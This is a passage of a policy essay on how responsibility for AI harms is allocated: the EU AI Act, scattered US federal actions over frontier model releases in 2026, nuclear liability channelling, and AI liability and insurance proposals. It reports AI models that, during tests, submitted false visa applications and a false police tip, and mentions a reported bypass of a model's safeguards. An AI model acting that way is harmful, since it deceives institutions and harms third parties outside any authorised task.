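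Notified bodies, which governments authorise to assess products before sale, examine only biometric systems and AI in some regulated products. When the AI Office supervises a system that needs such an assessment, it is responsible for the assessment but has a notified body carry it out. Recruitment tools do not need a notified body's assessment, so the first outsider to look closely at one may be an authority responding to a complaint.

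### Does the Act solve the problem or move it?

The best argument that the Act solves much of the problem is that it specifies who is responsible for what. If the recruitment tool turns away qualified women because nobody tested it for bias, an investigator can start with the toolmaker and does not have to decide afterwards whose job the test was. The toolmaker is close to being a lead party for compliance, although claims for compensation depend on other laws. If a customer changes the product, Article 25 gives that role to the customer. The duties to share information also make ignorance a weaker excuse, because a toolmaker that never asked about a model's known failures would struggle to show that its ignorance was reasonable.

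Reed and colleagues, by contrast, argue against putting the full burden on any one company. Knowledge of a model and knowledge of its use usually lie with different companies, so a single company would have to answer for things it can neither know nor control. Sharing information helps only if the buyer knows what to ask and the supplier understands why it matters. Reed and colleagues also object that a regulator can confirm that a company ran its tests and completed its documents without judging whether the tests were any good. Whether the required steps make AI safer then depends on how well the people who wrote them predicted the harms. On this view, the Act has moved part of the responsibility to legislators and standards committees, who are harder to question than a toolmaker.

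Small toolmakers can rarely negotiate a large supplier's terms. The AI Act improves on contracts alone by giving these toolmakers a legal basis for demanding information, but the exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses partly undoes that improvement.

The Act seems likely to work best for a product with one maker and one stated purpose, such as the recruitment tool. It does less for the hospital's connected systems or for an agent that chooses its own methods, because the harm may come from a combination that no company assessed. Evidence on either point will come slowly, because under the Omnibus a tool lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the new requirements until its maker significantly changes the design.

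## Release of frontier models in the United States: many agencies and no lead regulator

The United States has no federal law that tells developers which authority supervises their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), as EU law does. Between June and December 2026, several federal bodies intervened over these models. Most relied on powers that existed for other purposes, and none was responsible for deciding whether a given model was safe enough to release.

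| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government access to models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both |
| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only |
| 30 June | Public access to Fable 5 returned |
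| 8 July | The administration cleared a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
| 4 October | Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 9 October | The Force told AI companies to report incidents |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Early access, if the developer agrees

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws. Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models are covered. The decision is based on a classified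 test of hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not count.

Three departments design the framework and consult three other offices. The order gives none of them authority to make the final decision on a release, and it does not specify what should happen if the government finds a danger. It also rules out reading its terms as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order cites none. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, calling such oversight "overreach".

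The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Congress and the courts can hardly judge whether officials are following a framework they have not seen.

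### Export controls as an off switch

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Commerce had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries,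 including Russia and China, but covered foreigners of every nationality.

It is doubtful whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question to Fable never receives the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Harvard essay points out that Commerce had classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules and had decided that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, partly because some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. On that reasoning, a ban on all foreign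 use would be hard to justify unless Anthropic's safeguards were failing to stop such answers.

Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its hosts, had reportedly shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

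Export law could not settle the argument because it regulates who receives a technology. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept serving every American, including any who wanted to hack a hospital.

In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. When asked whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself, he said that this was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

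CAISI tests models but cannot block a release. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of Commerce thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as inadequate. Both views could be right, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. But Kessler could refer questions about the risk to CAISI, which had not ordered the restriction. Lutnick, who signed the letter and has authority over both bodies, was best placed to explain the risk and the restriction.

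The models came back online after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company worked out this trade-off in private with officials whose legal powers concerned exports, whereas a safety regulator would have had to defend it in public.

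### A request that OpenAI accepted

The administration limited the release of GPT-5.6 without invoking any law. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch. OpenAI had already been showing the model to the government for a month. It agreed to release the model first to a small group of partners, but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

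*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Kessler's testimony to the committee supports this conclusion, since he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

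Holding anyone to account is harder with an informal licence than with a formal one. With a formal licence, an official signs the decision, and a court can usually ask for the reasons. If GPT-5.6 had caused a disaster after 8 July, OpenAI could have pointed out that the government had examined the model for weeks and cleared it. The government could have answered, also truthfully, that its process was voluntary and that OpenAI had chosen to release the model.

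### Whom to tell when something goes wrong

The Super Intelligence Force was meant to bring some of these officials together. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its co-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, and a Pentagon undersecretary. It sent its first notice to the industry five days after Trump announced the force.

Anthropic discovered in late September that its models had misused outside systems during tests. On 8 October it told the State Department that one of them had submitted 20 visa applications, and Philadelphia police reported that another false submission, a tip about a murder, had come from an Anthropic model. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the Force's full response. The Force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and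 called this "not optional", but its response did not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or name a penalty. The response mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies. Such a memorandum is usually a statement of intent that a court will not enforce.

State laws are more exact.

| Rule | Whom the developer must notify | How fast | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; if death or serious injury is imminent, 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | January 2026 |
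| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| The Force's notice | The government, those affected and the public | "Immediately" | October 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state laws cover "critical safety incidents", which in California mainly means death, injury and loss of control over dangerous models, so false visa applications might not qualify. The Force's notice is legally weaker but covers more. Under it, companies are expected to tell the victims, whereas the California and New York reports go to the state.

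The FTC has legal power over the companies because Congress authorized it to protect consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had begun its inquiry in the summer and was seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can punish a company for exaggerating how safe its model is, which is what California alleges in its suit over the Hugging Face break-in. It may also treat a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. That test is closer to a judgement about safety, but the FTC has no procedure for approving a model before release.

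Ferguson therefore helps to run a body that wants companies to report incidents quickly, and heads an agency that may use those reports against them. The conflict is milder than that of the offshore drilling regulator that also sold leases, but it could still make companies' lawyers wary of reporting. In November the Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This should produce more reports, but agencies would have to give up some penalties.

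### The decision that belongs to nobody

| Body | Power it used | What the power is for | What it could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Designating "covered" models under the executive order | Identifying models with advanced hacking abilities | Whether a covered model may go on sale |
| Commerce's export bureau | "Is informed" letter | Keeping technology from foreign rivals | Whether a model is safe in American hands |
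| CAISI | Tests that developers agree to | Measuring risks and developing standards | Whether a company may release |
| White House offices | A request | Advising and coordinating | Anything binding on a company |
| Super Intelligence Force | A notice, citing a memorandum | Coordinating the federal response | What penalty a silent company would face |
| FTC | Subpoenas over unfair or deceptive practices | Protecting consumers | Whether a new model should come out |

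By default, the developer decides whether to release a model. It knows the model best, but it also earns money from releasing it and does not have to justify its choice to any one federal body.

Several bodies can interfere with a release, but none can give a clearance that binds the others. Even weeks of government testing therefore offer a developer little protection, as Anthropic found three days after launching Fable. A dangerous model could also be released because each agency looked only for its own kind of problem. The NSA might find that the model is poor at hacking, the export bureau might see no foreign threat, and the FTC might find its advertising honest. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the blunt measures of June on the lack of proportionate remedies and of a trusted, standard way to evaluate models.

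### Three bills and one signature

An early attempt to create such a process left the decision with developers. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June would have made large developers write their own safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to check them twice a year, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. CAISI would have received reports of incidents within 15 days and of imminent risks within 24 hours. The draft drew immediate opposition because it would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years.

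Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who would have to decide whether to block a model.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The developer would still decide whether to release a model, and the regulator could intervene. If the regulator did not intervene and the model caused harm, officials would have to answer for not acting, but without a binding standard it would be hard to prove that they should have.

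Of the three, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require an official at the regulator to approve every advanced model before its release. By Thompson's causal criterion, both that official and the developer would have contributed to any harm that followed. The developer might use the approval as a new excuse, unless the law made clear that it was no defence. Victims would probably have no claim against the regulator, because American law generally protects the government from damages suits over officials' policy judgements. The regulator would answer mainly to Congress and to courts reviewing its decisions.

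The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers would still decide whether to release a model, but the regulator could block it. Evaluators who had watched a model's development would find it hard to claim they didn't know about its risks, but months of working in the developer's offices might also make them reluctant to oppose its release.

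None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses.

### Against a single regulator

A single regulator would give companies a single target to lobby. It would need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the developers or might hope to. Politicians could capture it too. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls a company's access to revenue could demand concessions, first for the public good and later to restrict speech. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises a similar concern about using safety powers to discipline companies that have fallen out of favour. This was plausible in June, since the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over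 the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk".

One regulator could also be a single point of failure, because any weakness its tests missed could be present in every model it approved. Amazon apparently found a way round Fable's safeguards that Anthropic and two governments had missed in thousands of hours of testing, although Anthropic disputes how much the discovery mattered.

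Rivalry between agencies can also expose mistakes. CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards gave Anthropic some independent support against the export bureau. But having many agencies gave little protection when it was most needed, because one department could shut off a model worldwide without any other agency's approval.

These objections are strongest against giving one body both all the testing and the decision. Congress could let several agencies test a model and publish their disagreements, while requiring one official to decide and give reasons. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process, and both Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress want Congress to define such a process. A statute could give a company a quick appeal to a court, which would have been valuable in June, though it would not remove the danger of political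 pressure.

### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). There is a good case for this, because a regulator has to judge a model before anyone knows how people will use it, whereas a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use everything it knows to prevent them. Relying on liability also means that a president cannot withhold a licence from a company he dislikes.

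But a court usually acts after the harm, and a developer cannot pay more than it owns. Bessent's argument also assumes that the creators are liable, which was doubtful in the case of the purchasing agent. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

Some members of Congress are trying to create the missing liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so a court would still have to decide what was reasonable. Trahan has drafted a separate bill that would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

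## Nuclear power: all liability placed on the plant operator

For more than sixty years, nuclear plant operators have had to pay for harm even if they took reasonable care, as Trahan proposes for AI developers. Nuclear law also goes further than the Oil Pollution Act, which let a fisherman sue Transocean under other laws. Under a rule lawyers call channelling, accident victims in most countries with reactors can claim only from the company that operates the plant, even if another company designed the reactor or made the part that failed.

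### The operator pays, whoever made the mistake

Two treaties set the pattern. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 has members in eastern Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. Their main rules are much the same:

- The operator is liable without proof of fault, though victims still have to show that the accident caused their loss.
- Nobody else is liable to the victims.
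- National law may limit how much the operator owes, but not below a minimum in the treaty.
- The operator must hold insurance or other funds to cover what it may owe.
- The courts of a single country, usually the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims.

Suppose a faulty valve lets radioactive steam escape from a French reactor and causes €10 billion of damage. A farmer whose land is contaminated claims compensation from the operator, EDF. Under the current Paris rules, EDF pays the first €700 million. France then pays up to €500 million more, and the members of a supplementary treaty together pay up to another €300 million. No treaty requires anyone to pay the remaining €8.5 billion. The valve's manufacturer owes the farmer nothing, and EDF can recover money from it only if their contract expressly allows this. EDF could also recover money from a person who had meant to cause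 the damage.

The revised Vienna Convention has a lower minimum, equivalent to roughly $400 million. Both treaties excuse the operator if the accident results directly from war or insurrection.

### The American route

The United States reaches nearly the same result without forbidding claims against the valve maker. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and extended in 2024 to 2065, the operator must hold cover that protects anyone who might be liable for the accident. If a court orders the valve maker to pay, the operator's cover pays, an arrangement known as economic channelling. State law still decides who is liable, but if the regulator classes the accident as "extraordinary", defendants must waive any defence that they were not at fault.

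| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought in advance | The insurers of the damaged plant | $500 million per site |
| Payments collected after the accident | The owners of all the country's reactors, about 95 | About $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year |
| Anything above that | Nobody, unless Congress acts | The Act only commits Congress to consider what to do |

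If the faulty valve caused $10 billion of damage in Ohio, the plant's insurers would pay $500 million. Reactor owners across the country would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor, which would take just over four years at the yearly maximum. If the damage were $25 billion, the insurers and owners would together pay about $16.3 billion, and the victims would have to ask Congress for the other $8.7 billion.

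The second layer gives every owner a reason to worry about how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect and grade plants. Insurers paid about $71 million over that accident, including legal costs, and began giving money to evacuated families within days. Channelling spares victims from having to work out whom to sue, but they still have to prove that the accident caused their harm. About 2,000 people who blamed Three Mile Island for their illnesses lost in court because they could not show that it had exposed them to enough radiation.

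### Who wanted channelling

A 1957 government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could cause up to $7 billion in damage and 3,400 deaths. Private insurers were willing to cover $60 million. Westinghouse and General Electric told Congress that they would not risk their whole companies on what was then a small business. American suppliers wanted the same protection from liability when they began to sell reactors in Europe.

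India departed from this approach in 2010 with a liability law, written with the Bhopal chemical disaster in mind, that let the operator seek compensation from suppliers of defective parts. American reactor makers stayed out of the Indian market, and in December 2025 the Indian parliament replaced the law with one that removed this right.

Insurers had their own reason to support channelling, which lets them put all their capacity behind a single policy for the operator. If the designer, the builder and the valve maker each needed a policy, insurers would have to set aside money several times for the same accident. Victims benefit too, because they can claim from one insured company without having to find out which of a hundred suppliers was careless.

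Critics object that the cap is a subsidy, because the operator does not pay to insure damage above it. The size of the subsidy is very uncertain. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. All three estimates rely on guesses about how likely a very large accident is, because too few have happened to measure the probability.

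Another criticism is that a valve maker has less reason to make good valves if it will never have to pay victims. It still has some reason, because the operator, which could lose a reactor worth billions, can demand warranties, and American suppliers must report safety defects to the regulator. These pressures work best when the operator can judge the supplier's work. They are weaker for a flaw in a reactor's basic design, which a small utility may be unable to detect.

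### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan belonged to neither convention, but its law also made the operator, TEPCO, solely liable without proof of fault. Unlike the treaties' minimum rules, the law set no cap on liability. It required cover of ¥120 billion for the site (about $1.5 billion at the time).

In December 2023, the government estimated that the disaster would cost ¥23.4 trillion, or roughly $160 billion at the exchange rate then. Compensation accounts for ¥9.2 trillion of this. That is about 77 times the required cover, nearly four times TEPCO's net assets a year before the accident, and about four times the whole American pool.

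TEPCO could not have paid, so the state created a body to lend it the money and took control of the company in 2012. TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities are repaying the body over decades, largely out of their customers' electricity bills. So although TEPCO's liability was unlimited, its shareholders did not bear the whole loss. The unlimited liability meant that the victims' claims had no ceiling when the state decided how to fund them.

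The reactors' makers paid the victims nothing. General Electric designed the earliest reactors, and Toshiba and Hitachi built others. Thousands of people sued all three companies, arguing that the channelling rule was unconstitutional, and a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016. Businesses from the area then sued General Electric in Boston, but the courts dismissed the suit because the businesses could claim from TEPCO in Japan. No court has had to decide whether the reactors' design contributed to the disaster.

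Sole liability also did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, well above what the plant could withstand, but managers asked for more study instead of building defences. If a ¥3 trillion accident would already bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to prevent a ¥9 trillion one.

### Four proposals for AI

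American law has no such rule for AI. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the law has not settled whether developers or users must pay. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts the possible answers into ordinary liability, immunity in exchange for safeguards such as outside audits, and compensation funds that pay without assigning fault. Nuclear law has elements of all three, because the operator is liable, the suppliers are protected, and a common pool pays compensation.

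The proposals that come closest to it differ in which elements they take.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what harm | Cap | Compulsory cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Every frontier developer that contributed to the model, jointly and severally | Catastrophes above a set size | None | None |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm their agents cause to third parties | None reported | None reported |
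| Weil | Companies that train or deploy advanced models | Harm from the models' special dangers, plus extra damages for risking a catastrophe | None | Yes, rising with a model's dangerous abilities |
| Trout | The developer alone | Catastrophes and near misses | Yes, at a level to be set | Yes |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a bill that any American state could adopt. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares frontier development to blasting and storing explosives, which are already subject to strict liability. The bill applies if a model causes at least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths, injuries or property damage must reach the threshold within twelve months, but can come from separate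 events. Only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run are liable. A developer that pays may recover part of the sum from other developers in the chain, according to how much each contributed to the harm.

In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute objects to contracts that pass liability to smaller firms, and its bill voids any term requiring such a firm to indemnify the developer. The bill exempts hosts, deployers, toolmakers and users from the new liability only, so a victim could still sue them for negligence. Nuclear law exempts suppliers completely, so they do not need their own liability insurance, but a host would still need it under this bill.

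The threshold produces an odd result. If a model contributed to 99 deaths in a year and did no other damage on the list, the families would have to prove negligence or a defect. If it contributed to one more death that year, none of the families would have to prove either.

Trahan's bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, is a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, which would help someone like the manufacturer in the purchasing-agent example. Stanciuc's short summary mentions neither a liability cap nor a duty to insure.

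Weil's 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed making companies liable for catastrophic risks too, through punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose a developer releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion one. The larger accident adds $100 million to the expected harm, but nobody could collect $1 trillion afterwards. If a court can charge for that risk only when the small accident happens, it has to award $10 billion in punitive damages ($100 million divided by 1%). A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The award would also be a thousand times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

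Cristian Trout, who writes on AI insurance, follows the nuclear model most closely. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposed that developers bear strict, limited and exclusive liability for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. He expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, as he thinks they have done in nuclear power. Insurers would do this only if they had a large enough stake to justify the effort.

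Liability and insurance also depend on each other. A company that owes victims nothing has little to insure. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

### A reactor has one operator and one site

A reactor stays in one place, and its operator needs a licence to run it. Instruments can usually trace a release of radiation to a particular plant. An AI model, by contrast, can run in many data centres at once, and once its developer has published it, strangers can copy and alter it. Victims may be unable to tell which model an attacker used, let alone whose version.

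The AI proposals also reverse the approach of nuclear law, which holds the plant's operator liable and protects its designer. The institute's bill holds the model's designer liable and exempts those who run it. The difference is small for a model that its developer serves from its own computers, because the developer is often also the operator. The developer of an open model is more like General Electric at Fukushima. Both made the important design decisions earlier, General Electric by decades and the developer by at least months, and neither controls the site where its design is used.

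The institute proposes making such a developer liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release, including those involving altered versions. A court would have to decide whether this wording narrows the bill's general rule, which covers all catastrophic harm and has no time limit. If it does, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing a model instead of keeping control of it. A firm that strips the safeguards from an open model using little compute would usually fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, so only the original developer would be strictly liable for the resulting harm.

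There is still a good case for naming the developer as the liable party. A few companies train frontier models, while many thousands deploy them, and most deployers could not pay for a catastrophe or prevent one by changing the model. But full channelling would remove a deployer's reason to limit what its agent can reach, and the developer cannot set those limits for it, just as the image model's developer could not keep the hospital's nurses at work. The institute's choice to leave other claims in place therefore seems wise, even though it gives up the savings from a single insurance policy.

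The American pool would be hard to copy too. It can collect nearly $16 billion because about 95 reactors contribute. If five frontier developers had to raise the same sum, each would owe more than $3 billion, and the accident might bankrupt the developer that caused it. A regulator could instead base payments on computing power or revenue, or charge hosts as well.

### When the loss exceeds the company

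In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability handles such losses badly. He imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage, and who can choose between three safety programmes. The table uses his figures to calculate the developer's total cost under each, which is the cost of the programme plus the average payment to victims or insurers.

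| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost, strict liability without insurance | Developer's cost, liability capped at $16 billion and fully insured | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $320 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | **$60 million** | $170 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | **$130 million** | $1.05 billion |
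| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $216 million | **$400 million** |

Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so the basic programme is its cheapest option. Moving from basic to comprehensive would cost the developer another $190 million but save it only $45 million, while saving all parties combined $1.6 billion.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a careful developer can escape liability altogether. On his figures, this helps only if the court does not require too much care. If the advanced programme were enough to avoid liability, the developer would adopt it, because paying $50 million and owing nothing is better than the basic programme's $60 million. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to stay with the basic one and risk losing the case.

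Compulsory insurance does at least as well here, provided that premiums reflect the risk. With a cap and cover the size of the American nuclear pool, the developer would choose the advanced programme. The comprehensive programme would be the cheapest only if the cap and cover exceeded $37.5 billion, and private insurers, which provide $500 million for a reactor site, are unlikely to sell that much. They would also struggle to price it, since they have no record of AI catastrophes. In another 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggested that the government sell the missing cover, with fees based on estimates from experts, including the developers' own. The scheme would reward experts for honest answers, but taxpayers would still have to back losses that nobody can estimate well.

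Facing ruin can also make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer awaiting trial over a catastrophe it cannot pay for might race to build a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive. If this failed, its owners would lose little more than they would have anyway.

### A reason not to look

Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection applies to any duty to pay compensation. If a developer tests its model for a danger and finds it, the results become evidence for a future plaintiff. They may help prove that the model caused the harm, and they show that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. A developer that never ran the test has less evidence to hand over, so developers may be tempted not to test. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test and report. Frontier AI developers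 in the United States are much less subject to such orders, although they hold most of the knowledge about what their models might do.

A developer can use its tests to show that it was careful, but that is a defence only under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, proof that the model caused the harm is enough to make the developer liable, so evidence of causation becomes more damaging. Ramakrishnan adds that this could affect how a developer releases a model. If the developer hosts the model itself, its logs may show that an attacker used the model. If it publishes the model, there may be no logs, but a negligence rule would at least let a court ask whether publishing it was reasonable.

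Weil answers the general case for negligence by arguing that some harms come from behaviour nobody knows how to predict or prevent. A court could then identify no precaution that the developer should have taken, even though building the model was dangerous. Ramakrishnan responds that a court can find releasing such a model careless in itself. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to foresee or prevent. He would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. That would narrow the practical difference between the two rules, though a developer could still win by proving that it had taken proper care.

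Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could counter the temptation not to look for harms by imposing extra damages on a developer that failed to investigate or disclose one. They could also make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not regularly employed independent evaluators. He doubts such penalties would be enough, because they depend on someone discovering the harm and winning a lawsuit. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision.

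The American nuclear regulator licenses each reactor, requires its operator to report faults and keeps its own inspectors at every plant, so it does not have to rely on the fear of lawsuits to learn what is wrong. The Future of Life Institute's bill does not change existing regulators' powers, and it does not require AI developers to test anything.

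## Product liability: a list of parties the victim can sue

EU product liability law gives victims a list of companies they can sue, whereas nuclear law sends every victim to a single company. Any company on the list that is liable may have to pay the full sum. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It expressly counts software as a product and applies to products first supplied or put to use in the EU after 8 December 2026. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so each member state has to write these rules into its own law.

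Liability under the directive is strict, but the victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Victims can therefore win compensation even where there is a responsibility void. In the earlier example of two connected hospital systems, one vendor's update to a risk score made another vendor's ward monitor less reliable, although everyone had followed the rules. A court deciding whether the monitor is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. If such an update was foreseeable, the court may find the monitor defective, and its maker would then have to pay for any injury the defect caused, even if it had tested the monitor carefully.

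### Who is on the list

| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a company that sells the product under its own name | Whenever the product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component it chose to include |
| Component maker | If its component made the product defective and the manufacturer had agreed to include it |
| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU |
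| Fulfilment service, which stores, packs or sends goods for others | If the maker is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Distributor | If the victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
| Online platform | On the same terms as a distributor, if consumers would think the platform itself was the seller |

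The manufacturer and the component maker can both be liable for the same defect. The other parties mostly stand in for a manufacturer that is far away or unknown. A shop that cannot name anyone further up the supply chain within one month has to pay, so it has a strong reason to keep records of its suppliers.

The later entries on the list fit physical goods better than software, because nobody stores or packs a model that a customer downloads from a server on another continent. If the developer deals directly with European customers and has no representative in the EU, the victim may have nobody in the EU to sue in its place. A host that sells access to the model might count as a distributor, but a court would have to decide that.

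Free, open-source software is exempt only if its supplier acts outside any commercial activity. A company that publishes a model free of charge as part of its business is probably not exempt. If a hobbyist's exempt code ends up in a commercial product, only the product's manufacturer is liable for that code.

### When a change creates a new manufacturer

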